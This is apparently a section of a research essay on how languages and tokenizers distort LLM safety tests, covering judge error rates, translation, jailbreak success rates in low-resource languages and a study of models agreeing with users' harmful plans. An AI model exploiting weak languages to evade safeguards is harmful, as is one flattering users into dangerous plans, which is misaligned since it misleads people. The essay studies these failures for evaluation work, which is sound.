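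Other checks found smaller differences between languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, one native speaker per language scored 400 responses for harm from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave the same score for 85% of the responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Agreement was almost the same in all three languages, at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73, on a measure that corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement. GPT-4o may therefore be about as reliable in Hindi as in English, at least for ranking responses by harm.

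*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports that its judge's safety verdicts matched those of native speakers in 84% of cases in Hindi and Bengali and 81% in Marathi. The highest figure comes from *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), which tested models that also read images. Its judge agreed with people on more than 92% of 1,280 samples, averaged over ten languages, though an average can hide poor agreement in one language.

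None of these agreement rates can go into the correction formula, because they don't separate missed harm from false alarms. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to work out both. The study used requests with parts in English, Chinese or Spanish, and two people labelled 185 of the responses. The published counts and agreement statistics imply that 15 were harmful. The main judge caught 14 of the 15 and wrongly flagged 6 of the 170 harmless ones, for a TPR of 0.93 and an FPR of 0.035. Even with error rates this low, the judge would report an ASR of 10.8% when the true rate was 8.1%. The audit was too small to give separate error rates for each language.

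Zhou and colleagues also found that judges are more reliable on refusals than on harm. In their pilot, replacing one judge with another raised the share of Gemini's responses counted as harmful from 6.4% to 17.4%, although the two judges agreed on refusals 97.9% of the time. The comparison between languages was more stable. Putting the harmful part of a request in Chinese instead of English raised the harmful share by 11.5 percentage points under one judge and 9.9 under the other. The gap between languages can therefore stay similar when the judge changes, even if the rates are very different. But this depends on each judge having similar error rates for both sets of responses, which is harder to assume when the responses are in different languages.

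Some testers judge responses with a safety classifier, a smaller model trained only to detect harmful text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that its classifier misses 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. If 40% of the responses in each language were harmful, these misses alone would lower the ASR by about 2 points in English and 9 in Hindi. Developers often summarise a classifier's performance as an F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms in one number and so has the same drawback as accuracy. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for classifiers, reports the TPR (as "recall") and the FPR as well as F1.

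Lenin and colleagues also found that a first version of their English classifier mostly judged the request instead of the response. When given pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. This is a serious fault in a jailbreak test because nearly every request is harmful, so the classifier would flag refusals too. A judge that interprets the request accurately but the response poorly could make the same mistake.

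Broader evidence, from general tasks rather than safety tests, also suggests that judges are inconsistent across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five model judges on five tasks in 25 languages. The consistency of their verdicts across languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. Researchers rarely check for such problems in safety tests. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. Only four dealt with safety or toxicity, and most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

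### Judging a translation instead

If a judge works best in English, a tester can translate each response into English before the judge scores it. Singhania and colleagues did this. *Minionese* does too, and its judge, the safety classifier WildGuard, is less reliable in other languages.

*Disentangling Language Effects* measured how much this changes the verdicts by having GPT-4o judge responses in their original language and then in English translations made by the model NLLB. The request and the scoring rules stayed the same. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of responses that GPT-4o had first labelled harmful and harmless, so the percentages below don't estimate how often the models were unsafe.

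| Language | Responses | Same verdict | Harmful, original text | Harmful, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Swahili | 148 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Lao | 75 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

In all four languages, translation raised the share of responses judged harmful, but only the increases in Igbo and Swahili were statistically significant. In Igbo, 31 responses changed from harmless to harmful and 14 changed the other way. The pattern was less consistent when the researchers had told the model to answer in a particular language, with the harmful share rising from 47.9% to 57.4% in Igbo but hardly changing in Swahili.

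The increases may have occurred because GPT-4o missed harmful content in Igbo that it recognised in English, in which case translation raised the TPR. Alternatively, the translation may have turned confused text into fluent instructions, raising the FPR. Native speakers could settle this by labelling the same responses, but the study had human labels only for English, Chinese and Hindi.

The choice of translator also affects the verdicts. The researchers translated some of the Igbo and Swahili responses with Microsoft's translator. In Igbo, the verdicts on Microsoft's translations matched the verdicts on NLLB's translations 72.6% of the time, and matched the verdicts on the original text equally often. Changing the translator therefore altered as many verdicts as translating the original text did. All three verdicts agreed for only 60.3% of the Igbo responses, compared with 75.7% of the Swahili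 responses.

Much of this disagreement seems to involve borderline cases. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful, which includes responses that discuss the topic without caution but contain nothing prohibited. When they raised the threshold to 4, the verdicts on the original text and on NLLB's translation agreed at least 89.9% of the time. Agreement may have risen partly because fewer responses count as harmful at the higher threshold, which makes it easier for the verdicts to match.

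Translation can also hide that a response makes no sense. Vij and colleagues print a Telugu answer to a question about whether a certain man is someone's biological parent. The answer switches between Telugu and English, and the annotators called it incomprehensible. The estimated English translation still has complete sentences about the man's birth and his career as a film star. A judge that saw only the translation might take it for a real attempt to share personal information.

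Translation can also lose tone and local context. Vij and colleagues found that models tend to avoid direct refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, where a blunt "no" would be impolite. In Cantonese, models sometimes told the user not to do something instead of saying that they wouldn't help. Translated literally, such an answer may not look like a refusal to a judge trained on English. But a judge can miss context even without translation. The judge read the Cantonese responses in the original, and the annotators complained that it didn't take regional circumstances into account. For instance, one copyright request involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

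How the judge defines success can matter more than whether it reads a translation. *Minionese* reports an ASR of 100% for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, but the native speakers in Anyanwu and colleagues' test judged only 11% of the same model's Yoruba responses harmful and found that only 8% showed understanding. The two tests used different requests, but that probably can't explain such a large gap. A more likely cause is that *Minionese* counts every response except a refusal as a success. It filters out incoherent responses first, but checks only their language, characters and length, so a response that merely repeats the request in Yoruba would pass. When a model understands little Yoruba, this rule raises the FPR towards 1, and translating the responses into English can't fix that.

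### Does tokenization make judges less reliable?

Tokenization could affect a judge's errors, but no study seems to have isolated its effect. Languages that a tokenizer splits heavily usually also have little training text, so a judge may do badly in them for either reason.

The closest evidence comes from question answering. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects, mainly in African languages, and compared their accuracy with tokens per word. Accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of these results remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. According to the paper, the amount of training text probably explains part of this relationship. Tokens per word is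 also a poor measure for comparing languages, and answering exam questions is a different task from recognising harm.

The results from the government institutes don't suggest that tokenization is the main cause of judging errors. Their judge disagreed with the annotators more often in French than in Swahili, although French has one of the lowest token premiums of any language and Swahili's is probably higher. A more direct experiment would give the judge the same response twice, once with ordinary tokens and once with the words split into smaller pieces, and count how often the verdict changed. This would keep the language, the content and the judge's training the same.

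A limit on the judge's input has a clearer effect. It lowers the TPR when it cuts off harmful content, and raises the FPR when it hides a late refusal from a judge that looks for refusals. Some researchers set the limit in characters, which makes it independent of the tokenizer. But languages also differ in how many characters they need to say the same thing. At the French length premium of 1.18, 4,000 characters of French hold about as much as 3,400 of English, while 4,000 of Chinese hold far more. Zhou and colleagues' judges read up to 4,000 characters in the pilot and complete responses in the main experiment.

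Tokenization could also affect judging by changing response length. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that ASRs in HarmBench fell as the token limit rose partly because judges make different errors on short and long responses. If so, a fixed token limit that leaves shorter answers in Telugu than in English would make the judge's error rates differ between the two languages, even if the judge read both equally well. Translating the responses wouldn't help, because the missing text was never generated.

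## Whether heavier splitting makes a model less safe

Token limits, per-token averages and judging errors can distort a safety score without changing the model. Some researchers go further and claim that splitting a language into many tokens makes the model itself less safe in that language. If they are right, the model would be less safe in that language even when tested with complete responses, good translations and an accurate judge, and the developer would have to change the tokenizer or the training to fix it.

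The argument has four steps.

1. Tokenizers split the words of some languages into many small pieces.
2. A model that reads a word in pieces forms a poorer internal representation of its meaning.
3. The model learned to refuse mainly from English examples, so it refuses when a request looks, internally, like the harmful English requests it was trained on.
4. A poorly represented request looks less like them, so the model answers it.

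Token counts clearly show that some languages are split heavily. It is harder to establish that this splitting makes a model less safe, because a language with little training text usually gets both few vocabulary entries and little safety training. Weak safety in such a language therefore does not show that the splitting contributed to it.

### A million forced choices

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that heavier splitting makes a model less safe. They tested six open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Each prompt states an opinion or a plan and invites the model to agree. In one, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation isn't basically theft.

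Shah and colleagues wrote two answers to each prompt, one that agrees and one that declines or disagrees, and used translation models to translate both the prompts and answers into the other languages. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of each answer under the tested models, without having those models generate text, and counted a choice as sycophantic if the agreeing answer scored higher. They preferred this method because models often write ungrammatical text in languages they're weak in, and a judge can't easily tell whether such text agrees with the user.

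Each model was given 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in each of 38 languages, so it made 188,100 choices, and the six models together made 1,128,600. Nineteen of the languages are high-resource and 14 are low-resource. The paper calls the other five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) "zero-shot" because they are almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing answer.

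| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were most sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities and drug use, as for neutral ones. For Qwen, it was 19.8 percentage points on dangerous topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. On the dangerous topics, several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

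Shah and colleagues then compared these rates with fertility, the average number of tokens per word. They report strong correlations for the general-purpose models. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, didn't follow the pattern, which the researchers attribute to tokenizers built to handle Indian scripts efficiently. Both models were hardly more sycophantic in the low-resource languages, most of which are South Asian, than in the high-resource ones, but their rates rose sharply in the zero-shot languages. The researchers call this "causal evidence" that safety depends on vocabulary coverage, and conclude that an inefficient tokenizer permanently limits how safe a model can be in a language.

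### How much of the increase could be guessing

The published rates allow a check that Shah and colleagues don't make. A model that can't interpret either answer should prefer the agreeing one about half the time. Every model's rate was well below 50% in the high-resource languages, so losing the ability to tell the answers apart would raise that rate even without a stronger tendency to agree.

Suppose a model guesses on a share g of the prompts and otherwise behaves as it does in high-resource languages, where its rate is s. Its new rate is

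$$r = (1 - g)\,s + 0.5\,g$$

Llama's increase from 24.1% to 35.2% would then require guessing on 43% of the prompts. Gemma would have to guess on 55% and Qwen on 80%. The other three models ended above 50%, so guessing can't account for their whole increase, but it could account for most of the rise. Mistral's rate, for example, rose by 29 points, and guessing on every prompt would have raised it by 22.

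Guessing would also explain why dangerous topics got no extra protection, because a model that can't understand the prompt can't tell whether it is about tax evasion or a diet. Poor understanding had a similar effect on the Konkani scores in Barbosa and colleagues' bias test. Shah and colleagues could test this explanation by adding pairs of answers to simple factual questions. If a model picked the right answer in Khmer only about half the time, its sycophancy score in Khmer would mean very little.

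Rates above 70% need a different explanation. The models may be more inclined to agree in these languages, or the scoring may favour the agreeing answer.

One possible cause is choosing the answer with the lowest average surprisal per token. If a tokenizer splits both answers more heavily by the same factor, both averages shrink equally and the choice stays the same, but it can change if one answer is split more than the other. Suppose the agreeing answer has a total surprisal of 60 nats and the declining answer 45 in both English and Khmer, so the model gives the declining answer a higher total probability in both languages. In English the answers take 30 and 25 tokens, so the averages are 2.0 and 1.8 and the declining answer is chosen. In Khmer they take 120 and 75 tokens, so the averages are 0.5 and 0.6 and the agreeing answer is chosen.

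The wording of the answers may also matter. In at least two of the paper's three printed examples, the agreeing answer repeats more of the user's words than the other answer does. A model can predict repeated text by copying it, even in a language it doesn't understand, so repetition might favor the agreeing answer most in the languages the model understands least. The researchers could check this by scoring the same two answers after a prompt that expresses the opposite opinion. A model that responds to the user's opinion should change its choice, but one that favors an answer because its text is easier to predict often wouldn't.

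Two fluent speakers per language checked the translations, which makes gross errors less likely. The published figures include how often the two agreed (90.2% of the time), but not how many translations they approved.

### What the correlation with fertility can show

Shah and colleagues measure fertility (tokens per word) by counting each string of text between spaces as a word. This makes fertility much too high for languages written without spaces between words, including three of the five zero-shot languages (Khmer, Lao and Burmese). *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), a comparison of 24 tokenizers, shows how large this error can be in Thai, which is also written this way. By this measure, Gemma 2's tokenizer uses 10.9 tokens per word in Thai and 1.4 in English, and GPT-2's uses 53.9 in Thai and 1.6 in English.

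Inflated fertility could strengthen or weaken the correlation. Fertility is also inflated for Thai, Chinese and Japanese, but they are in the high-resource group, where this should weaken the correlation. Token premiums would avoid the problem, and the researchers already had the parallel text needed to calculate them.

They also report that language family and script help predict sycophancy. For Mistral, resource group alone explains 67% of the variation between languages, and adding family and script raises this to 88%. However, 13 of the 38 languages use a script that no other language in the sample uses. If the regression gives each script its own term, it fits those 13 languages perfectly whatever the real cause. The regression doesn't include fertility, so the improvement can't show that splitting matters more than script or training data.

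The contrast between Sarvam-M and the general-purpose models seems to rest on a mistake about the tokenizer, although it looks like better evidence. Sarvam AI's own account, *Sarvam-M*, describes the model as the French model Mistral Small with further training, about a third of it in ten Indian languages. The company tried adding Indian-language tokens to Mistral's vocabulary, but the model lost a significant part of its knowledge, and extensive further training didn't restore it. The company lists this attempt among its failed experiments, so Sarvam-M appears to have kept Mistral's ordinary tokenizer.

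A chart in Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* shows that Sarvam-M's tokenizer splits Indian languages more heavily than Gemma 3's. Yet Sarvam-M had a sycophancy rate of 19.5% in the low-resource languages, compared with 26.9% for Gemma 3. If heavier splitting were the main cause of sycophancy, Gemma 3 should have had the lower rate. Sarvam-M is twice as large, which may have helped, but its training in these languages is the more obvious explanation.

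Sarvam AI's own tests also show how much training can achieve without a better tokenizer. On about 3,000 realistic conversations, scored automatically from 0 to 9, Mistral Small averaged 3.43 in Odia and Sarvam-M averaged 7.82. These scores measure answer quality, so they don't show that safety improved as much. Shah and colleagues count Odia among their five zero-shot languages, although Sarvam-M was trained on it. A low sycophancy rate for Sarvam-M in Odia would be evidence that training can overcome heavy splitting, but the paper's tables give only group averages.

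Comparing Sarvam-M with Mistral Small would have been more informative, because the two models differ in training but apparently share a tokenizer. Shah and colleagues tested the older Mistral 7B instead.

The training experiments in *How I Aligned Your Model* also conflict with the claim of a permanent limit. Further safety training made Olmo-3-7B much harder to attack in many languages, with no change to its tokenizer. Part of the gain came from the model becoming more cautious overall, but the tokenizer did not stop it from learning to refuse.

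A weakness in a heavily split language doesn't always come from a lack of training data. Regmi and colleagues warn that cutting Nepali words at every vowel sign produces symptoms that look like a data shortage, so developers may spend scarce money collecting text that can't fix the splitting. The rule that makes these cuts doesn't affect Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text, so developers who work in those scripts are unlikely to notice the fault.

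### Do fragmented words give a model poorer representations?

*The Token Tax* found a link between tokens per word and exam results, which could come from the splitting or from a lack of training text. Chiu tried to separate these two possible causes statistically.

On English tests, no property of the tokenizer predicted a model's score once Chiu accounted for model size. But on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in several languages, scores were higher where the tokenizer kept more words whole. Across seven models and 11 languages, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of single-token words went with a score 5.7 points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in fertility went with a score only 1.3 points lower, which was not statistically significant.

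Chiu then added rough measures of how much training text each language had. When the measure was the number of Wikipedia articles, single-token words still predicted scores but fertility did not. Both predicted scores when the measure was the share of the vocabulary in the language's script. Researchers use such stand-ins because developers rarely publish the real amounts, and whether fertility seems to matter depends on which one they choose.

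Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which all use the same tokenizer. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by 34.9 points in English, where 64% of words are single tokens, but by only 25.8 points in Hindi, where 4% are. This is consistent with the idea that splitting words into several tokens limits a model's performance, but also with a simpler explanation, that larger models gain more in the languages most common in their training data. The comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation because all five sizes were trained on the same mixture of languages, and Chiu describes the findings as correlational.

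*TokEval* (2026) compares tokenizers within each language, which removes some of these differences. In the 31 languages that its models were trained on, more splitting was associated with slightly worse prediction of the same text, by 0.018 bits per byte for each standard deviation of fertility. But across 215 languages, 184 of which were missing from the training data, more splitting was associated with better prediction. One possible reason is that more training on raw bytes helps a model handle languages missing from its training data. If so, heavier splitting could do some harm in Hindi but still help in a language with no training text.

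The cleanest evidence comes from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. The models had the same architecture, the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi training text, and the same starting values wherever their vocabularies overlapped. The researchers then took simple questions that nearly all the models could answer and altered the text in ways that change how it is split, such as typing errors, missing accents or unusual spacing.

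Altıntaş and colleagues report that fertility, vocabulary size and token premiums don't explain the differences in robustness between models. ByT5's tokenizer produces the most pieces because it turns every byte into a token, yet the ByT5 model was among the more robust, losing 22% of its accuracy on the altered questions. The model with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer lost the most, at 27%. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost only 17%, although its vocabulary has 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. However, it was less accurate on the original questions.

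How consistently a tokenizer splits words seems to matter more than how many pieces it produces. TokenMonster tends to split a word the same way each time, while other tokenizers may split it quite differently after a small change. A misplaced space in *gün sayısı*, Turkish for "day count", makes Llama 3.2's tokenizer produce the fragments *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*, which mean little to a model used to the correct spelling. With ByT5, the same error changes only a byte or two of the sequence. This suggests that unfamiliar pieces can do more harm than numerous ones, so fertility and the token premium may not reflect the damage a tokenizer does.

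Altıntaş and colleagues also cite research showing that splitting the same text differently can change a model's safety behaviour, but this doesn't show how much the ordinary splitting of Telugu or Amharic affects safety.

### Where refusals fail inside the model

The last two steps of the argument concern what happens between a model reading a harmful request and refusing it. *Minionese* measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. It paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and translated the pairs into 17 other languages. One pair, for example, asks for a letter encouraging violence against a group and a letter encouraging support for it.

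They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the model's internal activity. They scored it by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, with 0.5 as chance. The score was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in high- and middle-resource languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. It fell in the lowest-resource group, and for Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the later layers.

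The researchers also identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes English requests a model refuses from those it answers. In middle-resource languages, harmful requests often produced too little of this pattern to trigger a refusal, even though they could still be identified as harmful with the probe. In the lowest-resource languages, the sign of harm itself was weak or missing. The researchers conclude that the refusal mechanism still works in these languages but doesn't receive a strong enough signal.

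This supports the idea that refusals fail because a request doesn't look harmful enough internally, but it doesn't show that tokenization is the reason, because *Minionese* didn't measure how heavily each language was split. The ranking of the languages suggests that something else matters more. Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Guaraní use the Latin alphabet, yet the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in these languages than in Arabic, Russian, Korean or Japanese. Separation was worst in Guaraní, which in Câmara's counts needed at most 2.7 times as many tokens as English with any of the six tokenizers meant for worldwide use. Hindi's ratio with Llama 3's tokenizer is about the same, at 2.63, but the models separated the Hindi requests much better. A shortage of training text explains this pattern more easily than splitting does.

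Some of the measurements don't fit the proposed mechanism either. If refusals failed because the sign of harm was weak, languages with a weaker sign of harm should also show a weaker refusal signal. The two rose together in Qwen (correlation 0.53) but moved in opposite directions in Aya and Llama (−0.79 and −0.68). The near-total loss in Yoruba and Zulu may also not be typical of low-resource languages, since *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found no such loss in any of its 23 languages.

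### Attack success rates beside token premiums

If heavier splitting strongly weakened safety, attack success rates should tend to rise with the token premium. The table compares the attack success rates for translated HarmBench requests in *How I Aligned Your Model* with token premiums for the same tokenizers. The premiums for Llama and Apertus come from Serval and are based on news text, while those for GPT-OSS come from Câmara and are based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

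| Model | Language | Token premium | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chinese | 1.31 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | French | 1.58 | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hindi | 2.63 | 5.6% |
| Apertus-70B | French | 1.31 | 3.7% |
| Apertus-70B | Chinese | 1.40 | 9.8% |
| Apertus-70B | Hindi | 1.84 | 10.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Bengali | 1.69 | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yoruba | 3.14 | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Amharic | 6.76 | 2.3% |

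For each model, the most heavily split language also had the highest ASR, as the argument predicts. But three languages per model are too few to establish a trend, and the most heavily split ones probably also had less training text. Some differences in ASR also don't match the differences in premium. Chinese and Hindi have nearly the same ASR with Llama, although Hindi's premium is twice as high, and French has a far lower ASR than Chinese, although French's premium is higher.

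Other rates in the same test fit the argument poorly. Llama's ASR was 15.7% in Nepali and 5.6% in Hindi, although both languages use Devanagari. Olmo's ASR was 25.8% in Albanian, among its highest, and 7.8% in Amharic. Nobody seems to have published Olmo's premiums for these two languages, but most tokenizers split Amharic heavily, and Albanian uses the Latin alphabet.

The low rate in Amharic doesn't prove that splitting is harmless, though. Olmo may have understood few of the Amharic requests, and the test didn't measure comprehension. Heavy splitting could lower the ASR by leaving a model unable to understand requests well enough to give harmful answers, so a worse tokenizer could make the same model look safer.

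*IndicSafe* (2026) ran 5,000 translated prompts in 12 languages through two multilingual tokenizers, found no unknown markers, and concluded that missing scripts were not the source of the differences in safety. But the tokenizers came from IndicBERT and XLM-R, two older language models, not from the chatbots under test. Those two tokenizers split the prompts into only 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word, and a chatbot's tokenizer with byte fallback would produce no unknown markers however heavily it split the text.

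*IndicSafe* also found high refusal rates in several low-resource languages. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the Punjabi prompts, the highest rate the paper lists for any model and language. Mistral's small vocabulary probably splits Punjabi heavily, but this evidently didn't prevent the model from refusing. It may still have refused for the wrong reason, such as not understanding the request.

### An experiment that could settle the question

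To find out whether heavier splitting weakens safety, researchers would need to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. A simple experiment could compare two models on Telugu. One would use a tokenizer with many Telugu entries, and the other would use the same tokenizer with those entries disabled, so that it splits Telugu into bytes but still splits English the same way. Both models would start with the same weights, train on the same text and receive the same safety training in English.

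Adding the Telugu entries to a finished model wouldn't work as well, because changing the vocabulary at that stage can damage a model in ways unrelated to how finely it splits text, as Sarvam AI's failed attempt shows.

The researchers would have to decide what "the same training" means. Suppose Telugu text takes four times as many tokens in the second model. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the second trains on only a quarter as much Telugu text, and a difference in safety could come from the missing text. If both train on the same text, the second processes four times as many Telugu tokens and so gets more computation. Altıntaş and colleagues fixed the number of tokens. Their 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 with Gemma 2's. They also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that differences in the amount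 of text didn't explain the differences in robustness. A safety experiment should likewise try both methods, and repeat each run from several random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance.

Both models would then answer the same harmful and harmless requests in Telugu, with a token limit high enough for complete responses. Native speakers would judge harm and comprehension separately. If the two models understood Telugu equally well but the one with heavier splitting answered more harmful requests, splitting would have weakened its safety. If that model also understood less, the researchers would have to compare only responses to requests that both models understood. Further safety training in Telugu would show whether any remaining weakness was permanent, as Shah and colleagues claim, or could be removed with more examples.

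Researchers could start more cheaply with the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues released. These models have had no safety training, so researchers could train them all on the same English examples of refusals and then test them in Farsi, Turkish and Chinese. But the models are tiny by current standards and may not learn to refuse reliably even in English. If they showed no effect of splitting, larger models could still be affected.

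## What a language-fair safety evaluation requires

Fairness across languages can mean different things in a safety test. A tester can give every language the same number of tokens, give each language enough tokens for the same content, or check that each language meets a minimum standard, regardless of how the languages compare. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

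### Three meanings of fair

The argument for testing languages with equal tokens is that users pay by the token and products cap answers by the token. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, cite Ahia and colleagues' finding that the same exchange can cost up to 5.6 times as much in some non-Latin scripts, and object that these users pay more for worse protection. A test with equal tokens measures what speakers of a language get from a particular product at a particular price.

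An attacker with a fixed budget can make fewer attempts in a language that needs more tokens. At 5.6 times the price, the money for 100 attempts in English buys about 18. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 63% to 17%.

An equal-content evaluation uses the same requests in every language and allows enough tokens to answer them in full. The token limit then no longer favours one language, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the model. A developer needs this version to decide whether to change the safety training. However, it may not reflect what users see, because the real product might stop after 512 tokens.

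Lucas and colleagues want a minimum level of protection in every language, at least against the worst harms. This minimum can matter more to users than equality. Suppose one model has an ASR of 20% in every language, while another has 0.1% in English and 2% in Yoruba. The second model is 20 times worse in Yoruba than in English, but Yoruba speakers are much safer with it than with the first.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harm, and critics argue that a universal standard would impose one culture's values on others. Lucas and colleagues answer that the universal minimum should cover only harms such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, and that the affected communities should define local harms such as caste-based slurs. Beyer and colleagues argue that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, so a test should measure how hard it is to make a model depart from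 its developer's intentions, using only content that most or all developers forbid. Both approaches would test for weapons instructions, but only the first would test for a slur that no developer's policy mentions.

A developer deciding whether to release a model in a language should look at the minimum standard first, because the gap between two languages can be small when both have high failure rates. Comparing languages at equal content is better for finding out why they differ. Comparing them at equal tokens suits a claim about one product, provided the tester uses that product's real limit.

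### Eight steps

The protocol below combines the remedies from earlier sections with recommendations on sampling and reporting.

1. State the claim before testing, including whose requests it covers, what counts as success and how many attempts the model faces.
2. Choose the requests and ask native speakers whether each version asks for the same thing. If a request fails this check in one language, drop it from all of them.
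3. Publish each language's token premium on these requests, for the tested model's tokenizer and for the judge's.
4. Set a token limit that lets nearly every response finish, and report the share that it cut off in each language.
5. Measure how often the model understood the request.
6. Have native speakers label a sample of responses in each language, and use the labels to estimate how often the judge misses harm and raises false alarms.
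7. Pair every harmful request with a harmless twin, a request with nearly the same wording and a safe purpose.
8. Compare the languages request by request, give the difference with an interval, and report the worst language as well as the mean.

The first step requires more than a precise definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply that rule identically in every language, but the results would not measure safety.

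The settings also have to match across languages. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as conversation format and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A difference of that size between two languages could come entirely from the set-up.

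### Choosing languages, requests and twins

Lucas and colleagues recommend testing about 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of six levels of available data and a spread of regions and scripts. A test concerned with tokenization would also benefit from varying the token premium within each level. Guarani and Amharic both have little training text, but most tokenizers split Amharic far more heavily. Including both might help the tester separate the effect of splitting from the effect of scarce data.

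Writing the requests is harder than choosing the languages. A translation model may refuse to translate a harmful request, which is one reason *How I Aligned Your Model* translated harmless templates and filled in the harmful words afterwards. Safety experts who spoke the languages they assessed rated the resulting prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. But they assessed only 11 of the 60 languages and made 600 judgments in total, or about 55 per language.

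The twins need the same care. Beyer and colleagues contrast a plainly harmless question about stabbing a balloon to make it pop with a request for an email resembling a phishing attempt "to understand the warning signs better". A model that refuses the second request may be following its developer's policy correctly. *How I Aligned Your Model* handles this by dividing its harmless prompts into direct ones, which a model can answer in full, and bounded ones, where a good answer must leave out dangerous details. Only the direct prompts count towards over-refusal.

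Even after that division, the experts disputed about a third of the harmless labels. If the disputed share differed between languages, the test would show a gap in over-refusal that the model didn't cause.

### How far to trust the judge

Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check the judge by hand, for example on 100 responses. They compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million responses and found that the judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. In one of these comparisons, the models were all versions of Mistral 7B. If two judges' results can differ that much on versions of the same model, a tester has little reason to assume that one judge is equally accurate in English and Telugu.

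A hundred labels per language can reveal a broken judge but are too few to correct for its errors precisely. If 10 of the 100 responses are harmful and the judge catches 9, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, as Beyer and colleagues warn. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of responses in English and 8% in another language. With one attempt per request, the measured gap is 6 percentage points. With ten attempts, and a success whenever the judge flags at least one response, the ASRs are

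$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 18\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.92^{10} = 57\%$$

if the errors are independent. A perfectly safe model now appears to have a language gap of 38 points. For tests with many attempts, native speakers should therefore check the successes themselves, at least in the languages where the judge is weakest.

### How many requests are enough

Public sets of jailbreak requests usually contain between 100 and 500 prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate what this means for a test with 150 prompts and 75 successes. The ASR is 50%, with a standard error of

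$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} = 0.041$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%. To halve the width of that interval, the tester needs four times as many prompts. An interval of 48% to 52% would take about 2,400.

Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty. Olmo resisted all 200 original English requests in *How I Aligned Your Model*, but by the same method its true attack success rate could be as high as 1.8%.

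Rewording the same requests doesn't solve the problem. That test has hundreds of translated versions of each of its 200 requests, so it measures precisely how the model handles those requests across many wordings and languages. But because the versions of each request resemble one another, the effective sample size for a claim about harmful requests in general is still closer to 200.

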